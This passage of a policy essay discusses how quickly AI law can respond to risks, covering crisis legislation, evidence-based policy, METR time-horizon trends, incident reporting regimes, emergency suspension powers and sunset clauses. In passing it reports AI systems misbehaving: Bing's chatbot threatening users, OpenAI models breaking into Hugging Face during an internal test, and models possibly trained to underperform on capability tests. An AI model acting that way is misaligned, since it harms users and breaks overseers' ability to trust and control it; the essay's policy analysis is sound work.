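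The chatbot deaths could be a cascade of this kind, since nobody has shown whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. Judging AI by remembered examples makes people worry too much about the last incident, but it also makes them worry too little about a catastrophe with no precedent.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made a related criticism of financial law. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, about eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt and five weeks after the telephone company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. Romano (2005) reviewed the research on several of the act's main provisions, such as the ban on auditors selling some other services to the companies they audit. She found that most studies gave no reason to expect these provisions to work. Many of the provisions were old proposals whose supporters used the scandals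 to get them passed.

Romano's findings complicate the advice that campaigners keep a bill ready. A ready-made proposal passes faster, but it may address a different problem from the one that prompted lawmakers to act, as the AI Kill Switch Act would have done if it had passed after a break-in it probably didn't cover. She recommended that laws passed in a crisis expire after some years unless Congress renews them.

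John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied that financial reform rarely passes except after a crisis, because investors are scattered and the industry is organised. Once the public loses interest, the industry can weaken the rules or let them expire. The American record on AI fits Coffee's account fairly well. In calmer periods, companies got legislators to remove outside audits from the California and New York bills.

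### Waiting for proof

If laws made after a shock are often poor, policymakers might prefer to wait for good evidence. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that rules on AI had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that regulation shouldn't wait for evidence, because the evidence is biased. Companies fund much of the research and choose what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded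 in 1986. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation.

Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing rules about what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on deploying certain models. But they think weak evidence is a reason to immediately adopt rules about how developers go about their work, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI.

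They answer the objection that reporting rules could lead to stricter ones by saying that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence is for. This is a good answer, but it will not reassure companies that expect the evidence to support stricter rules.

They are less convincing when they call the downside of registering large models "practically negligible" and the burden of many other measures light. Sarbanes-Oxley consisted largely of process rules, and its requirement to assess and audit financial controls cost companies far more than the regulator had predicted. Although registering a model is cheap, a thorough outside audit is expensive.

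### What an 18-month delay costs

AI keeps improving between the day a law passes and the day it applies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on some tasks.

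Most of the SAFE AI Act, one of the bills before Congress in December 2026, would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the trend held, the length of tasks models can complete would double five times in those 18 months, growing 32-fold from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work. The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become after delays of several lengths, at METR's rate and at half that rate.

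| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 18 months | 32 | 5.7 |
| 24 months (AI Act's entry into force to its first possible fines for general-purpose models) | 102 | 10 |

The slower column matters because the trend may exaggerate progress on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and most office work is messier.

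*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, tested whether the trend holds after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put the 18-month multiple between 23 and 47. The task lengths were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

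A task 32 times as long is also not 32 times as hard. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for the models. The best models passed that range long ago, so the next five doublings may be harder than some of the earlier ones.

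How much the delay matters depends on the rule. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours would be as useful for much stronger models as for today's models, but a list of approved safety tests could be out of date before it became mandatory.

### Ways to shorten the delay

Much of the delay comes before a law passes, and drafting in advance is the obvious way to reduce it. The nuclear conventions of 1986 took only five months, largely because experts had already written the guidelines. Drafts of AI laws go out of date quickly, though, and Romano's criticism suggests that drafters should test them against each new incident.

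Incident reporting could make it easier to trace harm to AI. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system for the United States modelled on those for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a structured argument that the model did not threaten national security, with evidence for each claim. One claim might be that the model can't help people without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, whether or not it hurt anyone, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours.

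A government agency could then help contain the damage, examine the model, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. This last power would have mattered most in 1977, when a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and nobody effectively warned the operators of Three Mile Island. The agency could respond to each incident without a new law once Congress had created it.

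Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in 2026. Ortega notes that developers could write similar arguments for internal use, and the break-in is a strong reason to require them. The definition of an incident also depends on what the developer chose to claim, so an agency would need to check that the claims covered the main dangers.

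Emergency powers are the fastest option and the easiest to misuse. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's sales within hours in June 2026, but it had no published criteria and its legal authority was doubtful. A statute could let officials suspend a model immediately, but require them to give reasons and have a court or an independent panel review the order within days. Each order would also need an expiry date, because officials take a political risk when they allow a suspended model back.

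Congress could also write duties that start automatically when a model crosses a threshold, as the EU did with its threshold of 10^25 training operations, so that it wouldn't have to pass a new law when a stronger model appears. Casper and colleagues accept that training computation is a poor guide to danger, but they defend it for rules such as registration, where a mistake means some paperwork for a company. For a rule that could block a release, a test of what the model can do would be fairer but harder to run, since developers might train a model to do badly on the test and testers would have to keep inventing harder ones. Ortega's system is partly based on capabilities, with light duties for developers whose models pose no serious threat and heavier ones as dangerous capabilities appear.

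Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a fixed date, can make it easier to pass quickly, though they do not make it apply sooner. Legislators who are unsure about a rule may accept it for three years. Congress attached such clauses to some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and renewed them several times, until a few lapsed in 2020. Intelligence agencies defended those powers. A rule on AI companies might have no comparable defender when it came up for renewal, and the companies could let it expire just by preventing a vote. A compulsory review after two or three years, with the rule staying in force unless Congress changed it, would avoid this problem. Such a review would also have suited the NIH guidelines of 1976, which had no procedure for revision.
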